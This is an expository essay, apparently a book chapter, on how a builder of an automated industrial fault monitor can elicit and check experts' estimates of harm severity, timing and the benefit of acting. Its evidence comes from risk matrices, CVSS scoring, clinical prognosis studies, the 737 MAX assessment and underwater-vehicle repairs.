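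The published results show the same problem. "Dangerous capabilities" (the risk that AI systems become able to do mass harm) and "competitive dynamics" (the risk that a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems) both have an average severity of 3.49. But the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6%. The 95% intervals for these figures overlap, so part of the gap may be chance. False information has an average severity of 3.44, but the experts gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

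No single multiplier would correct the scale. Saeri and colleagues warn that the harms described at one level may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial column also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the lower limit for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. They did so because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

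A builder also couldn't use these averages as severity in the threshold formula, because they already include the chance that a risk does almost no harm in the five years.

### Risk matrices and car-safety classes

A *risk matrix* combines an ordinal rating of severity with an ordinal rating of frequency. Each cell assigns a risk level such as low, medium or high. Krisper repeats an example from Anthony Cox, a leading critic of the method, that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class. The matrix rates the smaller spill as medium risk because its severity is classed as negligible, and the larger one as high risk because its severity is classed as marginal or critical.

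But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger spill. The matrix ranks the two in the wrong order because its top frequency class has no upper limit. Its ratings therefore reflect that the larger spill is 160 times bigger, but not that the smaller one happens 840 times as often. Krisper also reports Cox's finding that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more frequent harms are milder, as is common.

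Some methods replace the grid with arithmetic on the ranks. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers multiply the severity rank by others, including one for how easily they could detect the failure. Krisper objects that a hazard is no less severe because somebody can detect it. The monitor should count detection towards the benefit of acting, since an early warning gives it time to prevent the loss. Multiplying the ranks would be faulty even without the one for detection, because ranks show only order, not how far apart the values are.

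Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of real quantities, and works on a tool that does this. Matrices remain popular partly because they are simple and need little data. They may be good enough for deciding which hazards to discuss first, but they are not enough for a machine that has to act on the result.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has a more careful scheme. For each dangerous situation, engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often drivers encounter it) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. They then add the three ranks. A total of 10 puts the component in class D, which has the strictest development rules. A total of 9 means class C, 8 means class B, and 7 means class A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

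Adding ranks makes sense if every step on every scale multiplies the risk by the same factor, because adding the logarithms of quantities corresponds to multiplying the quantities. Krisper describes the three scales as logarithmic, so adding the ranks is defensible. Their precision is weaker, since two situations with identical ranks can differ in risk by a factor of nearly 1,000 if each rank covers a tenfold range.

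The boundaries are also vague. Exposure rank 2 covers situations most drivers meet "a few times a year", and rank 3 covers those an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that comes up six times a year could fit either rank. Engineers may also measure exposure by the share of driving time instead of frequency, which can change the rank. Krisper notes that moving a component from class D to class C halves the development effort.

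Engineers are therefore under pressure to rate both higher and lower. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, point out that the standard offers no truly objective way to rate a situation and requires engineers to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. They also quote a warning that the cost of the higher classes pushes manufacturers towards lower ones. Rounding up is sensible when the rating determines how carefully to build a brake, but if the monitor took its severity figure from a rounded-up rating, it would stop the process too often on weak alarms. Nobody could tell from the class alone whether caution or cost had influenced the rating.

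### How far raters agree

*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely different experts agree when they rate the same case. It can be tested on a large scale in security, where organisations worldwide rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack needs the victim to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a band from "none" to "critical".

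Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users rate four flaws each. The users disagreed sharply on some questions. When asked whether a flaw in one component affects others beyond it, about 60% said no and 40% said yes for each flaw tested. A participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". In another case, an attacker plants harmful code on a web page and waits for people to visit. Officially, this attack needs the victim to do something, because visiting the page counts, but only 58% said that it did.

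Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two flaws they had rated before, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward, so the raters were inconsistent with themselves and had not simply become stricter or more lenient as a group. A builder who asks one expert only once cannot detect this inconsistency.

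More years of experience did not make raters more accurate. Raters who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to "low". The formula adds nothing to raters' first impressions when they choose answers to produce a score that already feels right.

Two severity systems can also disagree because they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found almost no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and three other systems for ranking software flaws. One of the three estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw rather than how much damage they could do. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that either system is wrong, but a builder cannot substitute one for the other.

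Psychiatrists also rated chatbot answers unreliably. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists judge 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight points, including the severity of potential harm. Pooled reliability was 0.27, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the answers. Reliability for severity of harm was 0.19. Such coefficients can understate agreement when the rated cases are much alike, but the psychiatrists also differed a lot in their average scores.

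Experts disagreed most on some of the most serious subjects. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of about 0.60 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. The gap is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Interviews showed that much of the disagreement was deliberate. One psychiatrist gave a high score for making the chatbot's limits clear only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. When the second psychiatrist scored an answer 4, the first scored it 2 in 96% of cases. An average of 3 would represent neither view. More practice might not have helped, because the two disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do.

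Much better agreement is possible. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) rated threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for letting software agents pay for things. One rater first assigned a severity band to every threat. Eight outside experts then rated 15 threats each, and their answers led to the same band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 ratings.

These experts answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing a band, and the researchers calculated the score from their answers. The questionnaire also specified the kind of system under attack, and each expert worked through two practice cases first. Neither the narrow questions nor the practice can fully explain the difference in agreement, since CVSS also uses narrow questions and the psychiatrists had more practice. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that raters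 were known to dispute, which made agreement harder. The psychiatrists had to make value judgments that rating the payment threats mostly did not require.

Wide bands also made agreement more likely. The medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Ten of the 21 questions are answered with 0, 0.5 or 1, and each half-point step moves the final score by about a quarter of a point. A score of 5.5 would leave the band only after about six such steps in the same direction, so two experts can disagree about several details and still count as agreeing. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.80 for the bands, but with only 25 threats its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

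None of these studies varied one feature at a time, so they do not show which feature matters most. For the monitor, the easiest lesson to apply is to describe one specific fault and ask engineers about injuries, repairs and lost production separately. If the engineers still disagree, the builder can see which part they disagree about.

### Agreement without accuracy

The 111 matching ratings show that other people can reproduce one rater's bands. Nobody could check whether the bands were right, because no complete public system using the protocol existed and there were no real losses to compare them with.

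Raters can also agree closely on a wrong answer. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three AI models grade the severity of what software agents did under attack. Krippendorff's alpha among the three was 0.91, and each model matched the reference grade in more than 85% of cases. Yet all three gave level 4 to every case whose true level was 6. They identified the worst single action, such as sending data outside, but did not account for a later step that had made it worse.

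Engineers could make a similar mistake about the monitor by judging a leak and a blocked vent separately when the real danger is having both at once. If they all do this, adding more engineers will only make the wrong estimate look more reliable. To detect the error, the builder needs cases with known outcomes. If the plant has had faults before, the builder can describe the conditions just before each one to engineers who don't know what followed, then compare their estimates with the actual losses.

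## Asking how soon the harm will come

Even a perfect estimate of the loss from a stuck valve isn't enough for a monitor to choose a response, because the choice also depends on how long the monitor can wait. If the damage builds up over hours, an operator has time to look at the process first. If the vessel could burst within minutes, the monitor may have to stop the process on weak evidence.

### How the benefit falls with delay

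*Time-dependent utility*, written $u(A,H,t)$, is the value of the outcome when a system takes action $A$ at time $t$ and the true state of the world is $H$. For the monitor, $A$ is stopping the process and $H$ is a real fault. Stopping immediately is worth 90 units more than letting the process run, and stopping later is worth less.

Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, describe three common shapes for this decline. Under *urgency*, every moment of delay adds to the loss, as when a leak steadily damages equipment. With a *deadline*, the benefit stays almost intact until a certain moment and then much or all of it disappears, as when a vessel bursts. With an *uncertain deadline*, nobody knows exactly when that moment will come, so the expert has to give probabilities for different times.

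The *expected cost of delayed action* (ECDA) is the expected value of the best action now, minus the expected value of the best action at a later time $t$:

$$\text{ECDA}(t) = \max_A \sum_j p(H_j)\,u(A,H_j,t_0) \;-\; \max_A \sum_j p(H_j)\,u(A,H_j,t)$$

Here $t_0$ is the present and $p(H_j)$ is the probability of each possible state of the world.

Suppose a real fault does 3 units of damage a minute, so stopping now prevents 90 units of damage and stopping in ten minutes prevents 60. If the chance of a fault is 20%, stopping now has an expected value of 10 units and stopping in ten minutes has one of 4, so waiting loses 6. If the chance is 5%, the monitor should let the process run both now and in ten minutes, so waiting loses nothing, however fast a real fault would do damage. If the chance is 12%, the monitor should stop the process now. If it waits ten minutes, it should let the process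 run, because stopping then prevents less damage and is only worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 14%, up from 10% now.

The estimate also depends on the event from which time is measured. Horvitz and Seiver point out that when a system detects a fault, nobody may know how long it has been under way. This hardly matters if the loss is steady, since each further minute adds the same amount, but it can matter a lot if there is a deadline. If the vessel bursts 15 minutes after the valve sticks, and the sensors take 6 minutes to detect the fault, only 9 minutes are left. A question about timing should therefore name the starting event, such as the valve sticking or the alarm going off. It should also describe what the equipment does in the meantime, for example whether a relief valve opens by itself.

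### A physician's estimates in Protos

Protos was an experimental program for medical emergencies that had to decide how long to keep calculating before it recommended a treatment. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) describe using an imaginary lottery to obtain the program's timing figures. The respondent imagines having an acute illness and being offered a special treatment that either removes the illness instantly, as if it had never happened, or kills at once and painlessly. The respondent states the chance of death that would make this gamble exactly as attractive as ordinary treatment at time $t$.

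If the answer is 2% for ordinary treatment given immediately and 2.6% for treatment given a minute later, the delay is as bad as an extra 0.6% risk of death. Horvitz and Rutledge measure such losses in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, so this delay is equivalent to 6,000 micromorts, or 100 per second. They summarised a series of answers with a straight line or an exponential curve.

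Protos estimated the probability of a disease as a range that narrowed as it calculated. At each step it compared the expected gain from calculating further with the loss from delaying further, and it stopped once the gain no longer exceeded the loss.

In one test, the patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which needed dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the loss rate for treating the serious problem late, Protos calculated for 40 seconds. By then the whole range lay below the action threshold, and Protos again recommended against the therapy.

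Another test involved a patient with very low blood pressure, caused by either heart failure or a loss of blood volume. Treating heart failure means removing fluid, while treating a loss of blood volume means giving it. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. After the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the assumed benefit decay eight times as fast, Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

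In these two tests, the timing estimates changed only the length of the wait, but Horvitz and Rutledge found other cases where a small change altered the recommended action. A faster loss could even make the program calculate for longer, because the action threshold rose as the benefit of treatment fell. The threshold sometimes stayed inside the narrowing range, so the program could not decide whether to act.

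These results come from simplified problems and show how sensitive such a program can be, but they don't show whether its timing figures were right. All the emergency-medicine estimates came from one physician, Rutledge. The lottery also mixes a fact with a value judgment, because the answer depends on both how much damage a delay does and how the person weighs living with that damage against dying.

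### Survival curves from trauma surgeons

Horvitz and Seiver asked trauma surgeons a more factual question. For each type of injury, the surgeons estimated how a patient's probability of survival falls with the time between the injury and arrival at a trauma centre. The researchers wanted to help paramedics, who rarely have a trauma surgeon at the scene, decide which patients to move first. They combined these estimates with a statistical model that inferred the likely injuries from what a paramedic could see.

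In their example, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has a severe permanent brain injury, for which faster transport usually makes little difference. But the model also gives a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, where delay is very harmful, so the patient should be moved at once. A builder who asked about timing only for the most likely fault would miss such cases. For the monitor, an engineer should estimate separate curves for a stuck valve and a cracked vessel, even if cracks are rare.

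The curves were not straight, so a single figure for the loss per minute would have misrepresented them. However, Horvitz and Seiver do not report comparing the curves with what happened to real patients, and the surgeons could have been wrong about both the shape and the speed of the decline.

Similar estimates were used in a working system, NASA's Vista program, which helped engineers on the ground monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Its second version went into service in 1993. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes an expert's estimate of how the probability of damaging or exploding an engine rises if the crew keeps firing it during a propellant failure. Stopping early was also risky because the Shuttle could miss its target speed and have to ditch in the ocean. Vista could rank possible faults by the expected loss from delay in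 reviewing them, but it left the decision to the engineers.

### Asking a person first

Timing estimates matter most when the monitor can ask somebody before acting. Suppose that asking an operator costs 1 unit and takes ten minutes, and that the operator is always right. If $B_{10}$ is the benefit of a stop after ten minutes, asking is worth $pB_{10} - 1$, because the monitor then stops only for real faults. Stopping at once is worth $100p - 10$. Asking is therefore better than stopping when

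$$p < \frac{9}{100 - B_{10}}.$$

Suppose the benefit decays as $90e^{-t/\tau}$. The time constant $\tau$ is the time the benefit takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. An engineer may find it easier to say when half the benefit would be gone, which is after about 21 minutes if $\tau$ is 30 minutes and about 7 minutes if $\tau$ is 10. The same curve describes a vessel that bursts after $\tau$ minutes on average and is equally likely to burst in any minute, given that it has survived until then.

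| How the benefit falls | Benefit left after ten minutes | Asking beats stopping at once up to |
|---|---|---|
| exponentially, $\tau$ = 30 minutes | 64.5 | 25% |
| exponentially, $\tau$ = 10 minutes | 33.1 | 13% |
| by 3 units a minute | 60 | 22.5% |
| all at once, after exactly 15 minutes | 90 | 90% |
| all at once, at a random time between 5 and 25 minutes | 67.5 | 28% |

As with the technician's inspection, asking also has a lower limit, here between 1% and 3%.

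If the true $\tau$ is 10 minutes and the engineer says 30, the monitor waits for an answer when the chance of a fault is between 13% and 25%, although it should stop at once. At 20%, this mistake loses about 4.4 units. The opposite error makes the monitor stop at once when it could have asked, which loses 1.9 units at 20%. Averaged over alarms whose chance of a fault is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two errors lose about 0.48 and 0.26 units per alarm, so overstating the time available is worse. At a plant where every alarm has a 5% chance of being real, neither error matters, because the monitor should ask in both cases.

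The last two rows of the table have the same average deadline, so an engineer who says "about fifteen minutes" could mean either. A builder who treated that estimate as exact would let the monitor wait for the operator even when a fault is 80% likely, although there is a one-in-four chance that the vessel bursts before the operator replies.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a related choice for software agents. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records or do other work that does not need the fact, and it can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in each period with probability $a$, so an answer takes $1/a$ periods on average.

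Suppose the agent has finished its other work and sent its question, and the manager is away. Another search is worth its cost $c$ when

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $\eta$ is the cost of the manager's time in answering, and $w$ is the cost of each period of delay. In one of their examples, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1. The fact has a 60% chance of being in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The agent should stop searching after five failures. If an expert had put the cost of delay three times too high, the agent would stop after six, and if three times too low, after four. The error does little damage here because each failed search makes success much less likely, so the agent soon gives up under any of the three estimates.

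When an agent has other work to do, it can make sense to ask earlier, because the agent can continue that work while it waits for the answer. The industrial monitor has no other work to do while it waits, and a real fault keeps getting worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong inputs, using 144 simulated sets of four tasks that shared one person. With correct inputs, their method's average loss was 0.10% higher than that of the best possible policy. Errors in the estimated chance of finding the fact or reaching the person raised this average gap to at most 0.74%, but the gap reached 10.3% in the worst single case, where the method underestimated how often the person was available. The tests did not vary the loss from delay. The model also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess, so it leaves out the monitor's option of stopping the process without an answer.

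Their point about sharing one person does apply to the monitor. If the operator has to deal with another alarm first, the answer may take twenty minutes instead of ten. With a $\tau$ of 30 minutes, asking then beats stopping only up to 17%, instead of 25%. The builder therefore needs an estimate of how long a reply takes when several alarms go off together.

### How well doctors judge time

An expert's estimate of timing can realistically be off by a factor of three. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked doctors referring patients to hospice care in Chicago how long each patient would live. The study covered 343 doctors and 468 patients. The patients lived for a median of 24 days, and only 20% of the predictions were accurate. White, Reid and colleagues (2016) report in *A Systematic Review of Predictions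 of Survival in Palliative Care* that the median prediction was 77 days. UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) reports that predictions averaged 5.3 times actual survival. An average of individual ratios can be much higher than a ratio of medians because a few patients who die within days of an optimistic prediction raise it sharply.

Christakis and Lamont found that the most experienced doctors were the most accurate, but that accuracy fell the longer a doctor had known the patient. An engineer who has looked after the same plant for years might have a similar problem, although we can't infer that from a study of doctors.

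White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with more than 12,000 predictions of how long patients would survive. When clinicians chose from a list of time ranges, 23% to 78% of their answers were right, depending on the study. When they gave a number of days, most studies found that they overestimated. No profession was consistently better than the others. Four studies asked for the probability that a patient would survive to a given time, and these answers tended to be somewhat more accurate.

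A later study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), compared several ways of asking. It followed 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales and collected predictions from about 431 doctors and 777 nurses. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse made a joint prediction of survival for days, weeks or months, which was right 61.9% of the time. When choosing among ten narrower ranges, doctors and nurses were each right only about a third of the time.

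Mistakes about imminent deaths matter most for an automatic system. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 94 of 122 cases. But they identified only 37% of the 251 patients who died within a week. They had predicted that 51 of the 251, about one in five, would live more than four weeks. If a monitor relied on such estimates, its warnings that time was short would usually be right, but the absence of a warning would not mean it was safe to wait.

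The doctors did much better with probabilities. On average, they gave patients a 58.2% chance of surviving 30 days, and 60.3% survived. That alone is a weak test, because a doctor who knew nothing about individual patients could match the average by giving everyone a 60.3% chance. Stone and colleagues also measured the average squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. The doctors scored 0.169 at 30 days, compared with 0.239 for giving everyone 60.3%, so they did have information about individual patients.

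Another good format is to ask for several points on the curve. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists made three estimates for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer: how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live, how long half would live, and how long the best-off 10% would live. Half of the patients outlived the middle estimate, 10% died before the lowest one and 17% outlived the highest. The range between the outer estimates therefore contained 73% of patients, close to the intended 80%. The middle estimates were still imprecise for individual patients, and most were round figures such as 3, 6 or 12 months.

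For the monitor, the builder could ask how long it would take for one in ten such faults to burst the vessel, then half, then nine in ten. If the true range is 5 to 25 minutes, with every moment equally likely, the right answers are 7, 15 and 23 minutes. With only the middle answer, the builder might think it safe to wait ten minutes for an operator, when more than one in ten faults would have burst the vessel by then.

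Shortening timing estimates does not reliably correct them, because the errors do not always run in the same direction. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* repeats a researcher's remark that doctors' predictions would have been slightly more accurate if divided by two. But *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* covers 200 patients in better health than those in a hospice, and doctors predicted too short a life for 87 of them and too long a life for 46. In a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in palliative care, which *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes, 45% of predictions were too long and 35% were accurate, which leaves about 20% that were too short. A correction that improved predictions for one of these groups would have made them worse for another.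 There is even less reason to apply a figure from cancer care to engineers who are judging minutes, so a builder needs records of past faults from the same kind of plant to find out whether its engineers tend to expect harm too early or too late.

### Pilots' response time and the 737 MAX

An estimate of how soon a harm will come is of little use without an estimate of how soon people will respond. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of the software doing this by mistake.

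Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedures they had memorised. US guidance allowed such assumptions. Partly on this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That class determined how strict the safety requirements were for the systems that supported MCAS.

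Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted tail movement that forced the nose down, not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the accidents, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced misleading airspeed and altitude readings, so the crews had several alarms to interpret at once.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had experienced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights, and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed.

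The NTSB gives no figure for "immediate", but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) cites federal guidance indicating that pilots should recognise and react to such a failure within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of having informed the regulator. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the expected four-second reaction contributed to the "major" classification.

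One slow response doesn't establish how long pilots usually take, and the crashes had other causes, including a design that could act on a single faulty sensor and pilots who had not been told about MCAS. Still, the case shows how a wrong estimate of timing can make the severity estimate wrong too. Boeing's chief engineer for the aircraft told the committee that he had always known the failure would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, but the lower severity class assumed that they would intervene in time. For the monitor, the condition "nobody stops it" excludes any such intervention from $S$, so the builder has to estimate the operator's response separately, from tests in which all the alarms go off together.

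### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car engineers compare the two times explicitly. ISO 26262 defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible dangerous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. If a braking fault could cause a dangerous event after 200 milliseconds and detection takes 50, the car has at most 150 milliseconds left to reach a safe state.

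The interval is the shortest time in which harm could follow a fault, so an expert's average would be the wrong number to use. For a vessel that could burst at any time between 5 and 25 minutes after a fault, the interval is 5 minutes, not the average of 15. A monitor that can detect the fault and stop the process within seconds easily meets the requirement, but it would not if it first waited ten minutes for an operator.

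This rule is much stricter than the expected-value calculation, in which asking was better than stopping up to a 28% chance of a fault. The interval doesn't depend on how likely the fault is or on the loss from a needless stop. For a fault that could kill somebody, a builder may well prefer the stricter rule. But if every alarm has only a 5% chance of being real, stopping each time loses 5 units per alarm on average, while asking gains about 2.4. If an operator could answer within four minutes, the monitor could ask and still stop the process in time.

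## Asking how much acting would help, and what it is worth

In the basic example, stopping the process prevents the whole loss from a fault, but a real stop may come too late to prevent all of it. If 40 units of damage remain, the company loses 50 units, including the 10 units of lost production, instead of 100. $B$ is then 50 rather than 90, and the action threshold rises from 0.10 to 10/(50 + 10), or about 0.17.

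An engineer asked how "beneficial" a stop would be has to answer a factual question about how much damage the stop would prevent and a value question about how that damage weighs against the harm done by stopping. The builder should ask the two questions separately.

### Asking for both outcomes

For the factual part, the builder can ask what the company would lose if the cooling valve stuck and the process kept running, and what it would lose if the monitor stopped the process one minute after the alarm. Here the losses are 100 and 50 units, so stopping saves 50. If the builder asked for the "benefit" of stopping instead, the answer could be 60 units (the damage prevented), 60% (the same damage as a proportion) or 50 units (the damage prevented minus lost production). A builder who mistook the 50 for the damage prevented would subtract lost production a second time and set the threshold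 at 0.20.

Doctors often mix up such answers. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 542 American clinicians to estimate, for each of four invented patients, the risk of a bad outcome without treatment and the chance that treatment would prevent it. The table gives their median answers, with the range the evidence supports in brackets.

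| Treatment and outcome | Risk without treatment | Chance that treatment prevents it | Clinicians whose second answer exceeded their first |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin, stroke | 5% (0.4–2%) | 50% (0.2–1%) | 70% |
| blood-pressure drugs, heart attack or similar | 10% (3–12%) | 30% (0–3.3%) | 63% |
| bone-strengthening drugs, hip fracture | 10% (0.3–1%) | 40% (0.1–0.4%) | 63% |
| statins, heart attack or similar | 10% (2–5%) | 20% (0.3–2%) | 60% |

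A drug can't prevent more strokes than would otherwise happen, so most of these pairs of answers are impossible. Many clinicians seem to have given the relative reduction, the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. Morgan and colleagues mention a US official who made this mistake about plasma therapy for COVID-19, claiming it would have saved 35 patients in 100 when the true figure was about 3. But this mistake can't explain all the answers, because between 38% and 54% of the clinicians gave answers above even the highest relative reduction the evidence supported.

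Asking for the outcome with treatment instead of the benefit would expose the impossible answers, although Morgan and colleagues didn't test that wording. It wouldn't correct the estimates in the first column, where the median was too high for three of the four patients. Similarly, for the monitor, if an engineer overstates the loss from a fault that isn't stopped, $B$ will still be too high even if the builder subtracts correctly.

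### How accurate clinicians' expectations are

Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017), in *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, reviewed 48 studies covering 13,011 clinicians. They could compare clinicians' answers with a correct one for 28 benefits and 69 harms. The majority of clinicians answered correctly for only 3 of those benefits and 9 of those harms.

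Most clinicians overestimated seven of the 22 benefits with information on direction and underestimated two. Most clinicians underestimated 20 of 58 harms and overestimated three. The more common errors, overestimating benefits and underestimating harms, both lower the action threshold. If an engineer doubles the monitor's $B$ to 180 and halves $C$ to 5, the threshold falls from 10% to 2.7%.

A later survey, *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* (Treadwell, Wong and colleagues, 2020), found a different pattern. In it, 443 British family doctors estimated how much various treatments change a patient's risk. About 88% of the answers were too high and 9% too low, for harms as well as benefits. The correct change averaged 2.9 percentage points, and the doctors' estimates were off by an average of 17.5 points. Because the true values were so close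 to zero, the doctors had little room to guess too low.

Exaggerated benefits and harms cancel out only if both are too high by the same factor, and there is no guarantee that they are. The errors occurred even though the survey explained what an absolute change in risk is and phrased each question as a number of patients out of 100.

These studies mostly test whether doctors remember published results. An engineer usually has no trial to remember and must work out the effect of a stop from how the equipment behaves, so engineers' errors may differ in size from doctors'. But engineers also find it hard to apply average results to a particular case, which is one of the causes Hoffmann and Del Mar suggest for the doctors' errors, according to AMA's *Clinicians often misestimate interventions' harms, benefits*.

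### Underwater vehicles and their repairs

Autonomous underwater vehicles are uncrewed submarines that steer themselves, and one that breaks down under sea ice may never come back. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, studied a vehicle called the ISE Explorer. At a workshop in January 2010, five experts agreed on a probability, $P_M$, that the planned repair for each known fault would eliminate it. The risk model then used

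$$P(\text{loss} \mid \text{fault, repair}) = P(\text{loss} \mid \text{fault}) \times (1 - P_M).$$

If a fault has a 10% chance of causing loss of the vehicle and $P_M$ is 0.9, the repair cuts that chance to 1%. If $P_M$ should have been 0.5, the chance is actually 5%. For one 336 km mission, the experts' estimates lowered the calculated risk of loss by 24%, which can be enough to decide whether a mission goes ahead.

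Brito and Dawson compared the estimates for 45 faults with what happened on 20 later missions by two identical vehicles. Five faults came back, none of them among the 30 that the experts had given more than an even chance of repair, so the experts were good at telling strong repairs from weak ones. It is harder to judge whether the probabilities themselves were accurate. Together they implied that about 13 of the 45 repairs would fail, but an unfixed fault may not reappear within 20 missions.

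The researchers then fitted a statistical model for the probability $q$ that a fault stays away. They began with eight explanatory variables, including whether the engineers understood the fault and whether they had tested the repair, and kept two. Apart from a term for random variation, the result was

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = 6.67\,P_M + 0.865\,E,$$

where $E$ is the working time that went into the repair. Both coefficients are very uncertain. The 90% range for the first runs from 3.2 to 13.1, and for the second from 0.24 to 2.1.

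Brito and Dawson conclude that the experts' probability is informative but not sufficient, and that the experts probably gave too little weight to effort. They suspect that time pressure led to quick fixes. But in their data, nobody had carried out the planned repair or any other for three of the five faults that came back, which could explain some of the failures more simply.

The evidence has weaknesses. Five returning faults are very few for a model of this kind. The experts also reported the effort at a second workshop, after the missions, when they could have known which repairs had failed.

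For a builder, the lesson is to ask separately whether an action will happen as planned and how well it would work if it did. Suppose the monitor's stop always halts production, but the valve that isolates the vessel closes properly four times in five. If a proper closure prevents the full loss of 100 units and a failed one prevents nothing, $B$ is 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70, and the threshold is 12.5%. An engineer who pictured only a successful stop would estimate $B$ at 90.

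An earlier paper, *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018), examined whether optimists or pessimists make better forecasters, using another vehicle, the Nereid-UI. It took five experts' estimates for 113 possible failures and combined the lower and higher ones separately. For a five-hour mission, the optimistic estimates gave an 18% chance of losing the vehicle and the pessimistic ones 45%, which implied about 13 and 9 successes over 16 missions.

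Brito and Chang count six successes and recommend using the pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments. But the vehicle must have survived more than six missions, since it kept going out on further ones, so they appear to have compared forecasts of loss with a milder kind of failure. Nine of the 16 missions also lasted only about two hours or less. Both problems make the study weak support for trusting pessimists.

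### Gambles and years of life

Even when the engineer's facts are perfect, we still have to ask what acting is worth. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains, with simple examples, the two standard ways health economists quantify how bad a harm is.

In a *standard gamble*, a person chooses between a state of ill health for certain and a gamble that ends in either full health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens at an 80% chance of full health, the person values the ill health at 0.8, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The lottery used for the timing figures in Protos was a variant of this method.

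In a *time trade-off*, the person gives up length of life instead of safety. Someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches as attractive as seven years in full health values life with the headaches at 0.7.

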